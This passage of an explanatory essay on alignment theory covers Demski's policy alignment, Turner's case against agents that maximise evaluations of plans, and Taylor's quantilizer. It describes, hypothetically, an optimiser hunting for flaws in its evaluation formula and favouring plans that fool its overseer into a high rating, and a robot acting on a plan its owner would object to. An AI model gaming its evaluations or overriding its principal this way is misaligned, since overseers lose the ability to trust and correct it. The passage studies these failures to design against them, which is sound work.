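| Reading 1 | 20% | 40 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Reading 2 | 80% | 10 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

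Both readings explain the person's decision to carry an umbrella and all their other choices. Suppose the genie puts the chance of rain at 15% and combines this with the person's utilities. Under reading 1, going without the umbrella loses 6 points on average and carrying it loses 4.25, so the genie recommends carrying it. Under reading 2, the losses are 1.5 and 17, so the genie recommends leaving it at home. A genie that takes only the person's utilities therefore needs to know which reading is correct, and the person's choices don't reveal this.

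Demski proposed that a robot should do what the person would expect to be best. When the robot has evidence *e*, it should choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ *P*ₕ(*s* | the robot takes *a* when it has evidence *e*) × *U*ₕ(*s*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *s*, and *P*ₕ and *U*ₕ are the person's own probabilities and utilities. Both readings of the umbrella give the same answer, because the formula never separates the two. Demski called this policy alignment.

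The difference matters most when the person and the robot disagree. The robot may think a plan has many good consequences while the person thinks it has many bad ones, and they may have no time to settle the question. A robot that adopts only the person's utilities will then carry out the plan, but a policy-aligned robot won't if it knows the person would object.

A critic in the comments thought the first robot was right, because an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner doesn't know that it knows. Demski answered that the owner judges the robot's whole policy, not the single purchase. If the owner thinks the robot is reliable about lottery numbers, they will approve of a policy of buying a ticket whenever it is confident. If they have good reason to think it unreliable, it shouldn't buy one. The same reasoning answers much of the complaint that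 human beliefs are poor, since someone who trusts a weather model more than their own guesses will want the robot to act on the model.

Some of the complaint remains. People's probabilities are often inconsistent, so the formula has to correct them, and deciding what counts as an error is as hard for beliefs as it is for values. People also can't picture a policy whose inputs they don't understand. Demski suggested letting the robot choose among short descriptions of policies, but admitted that a short computer program can be just as hard to understand. The robot also needs its own beliefs to estimate the person's, and it can get these wrong. LessWrong posts still linked to Demski's argument in 2025, but it seems to remain a research direction rather than a finished formula.

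### Whether to search every plan for the highest score

Alex Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) argues against building an agent that, like the genie, searches for the plan with the highest evaluation. Any evaluation people can write will have flaws, and such an agent has a reason to look for them. Suppose a formula greatly overrates one table in a thousand. About 16 of the commuter's 16,384 tables are then overrated, and the genie needs to find only one that scores above all the sound ones. A larger set of tables would contain more of these errors.

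Turner illustrates this with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child comes to care about working hard. The other comes to care about how highly the mother would rate each plan, so would welcome a plan that fooled her into giving a very high rating. The first child would have no reason to choose that plan, because it involves no hard work. Turner wanted AI designers to aim for the first kind of motivation and thought they could achieve it without a flawless evaluation. For example, people who love their families don't search through every possible act for the one that scores highest on a formula for love.

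One reply is that a formula about the world can't be fooled as a person can. Mennen's utility function counts the paperclips in each hypothesis, so a photograph of paperclips doesn't add to the count. If the formula is exactly right, the table with the highest score is the best one. This is correct, but the objection still applies to human preferences, for which nobody expects to have an exactly right formula.

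The reply works better for some indirect formulas than for others. If the genie shows every table to a simulated person and asks for a score, the highest-scoring table may be the one that best persuades the person, perhaps because it contains a very clever argument. If the person must write down a utility function without seeing any tables, no table can persuade them, though the function may still contain mistakes for the genie to find. Christiano's simulated person could use either method, so the outcome would depend on whether they saw the danger.

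Another reply is that any capable agent has to compare plans somehow. The first child must still decide whether to revise chemistry or history, and will sometimes misjudge which is harder work. The more plans the child considers, the more likely it is that the most attractive one ranks first because of a misjudgement. Turner's proposal reduces this danger by having the agent's values guide which plans it thinks of, so that it never looks for the strangest ones. This doesn't help a genie, because Fallenstein defined a genie as something that considers every plan.

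An author who accepts the objection could instead limit the optimiser's choice. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" (2016) takes a range of plans that a person might ordinarily make, ranks them by the formula, and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Any disaster is at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the person picked an ordinary plan at random. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the risk is at most one in 10,000, however highly the formula ranks that plan. In exchange, the author gives up the best table and has to write a second formula that defines which plans are ordinary.
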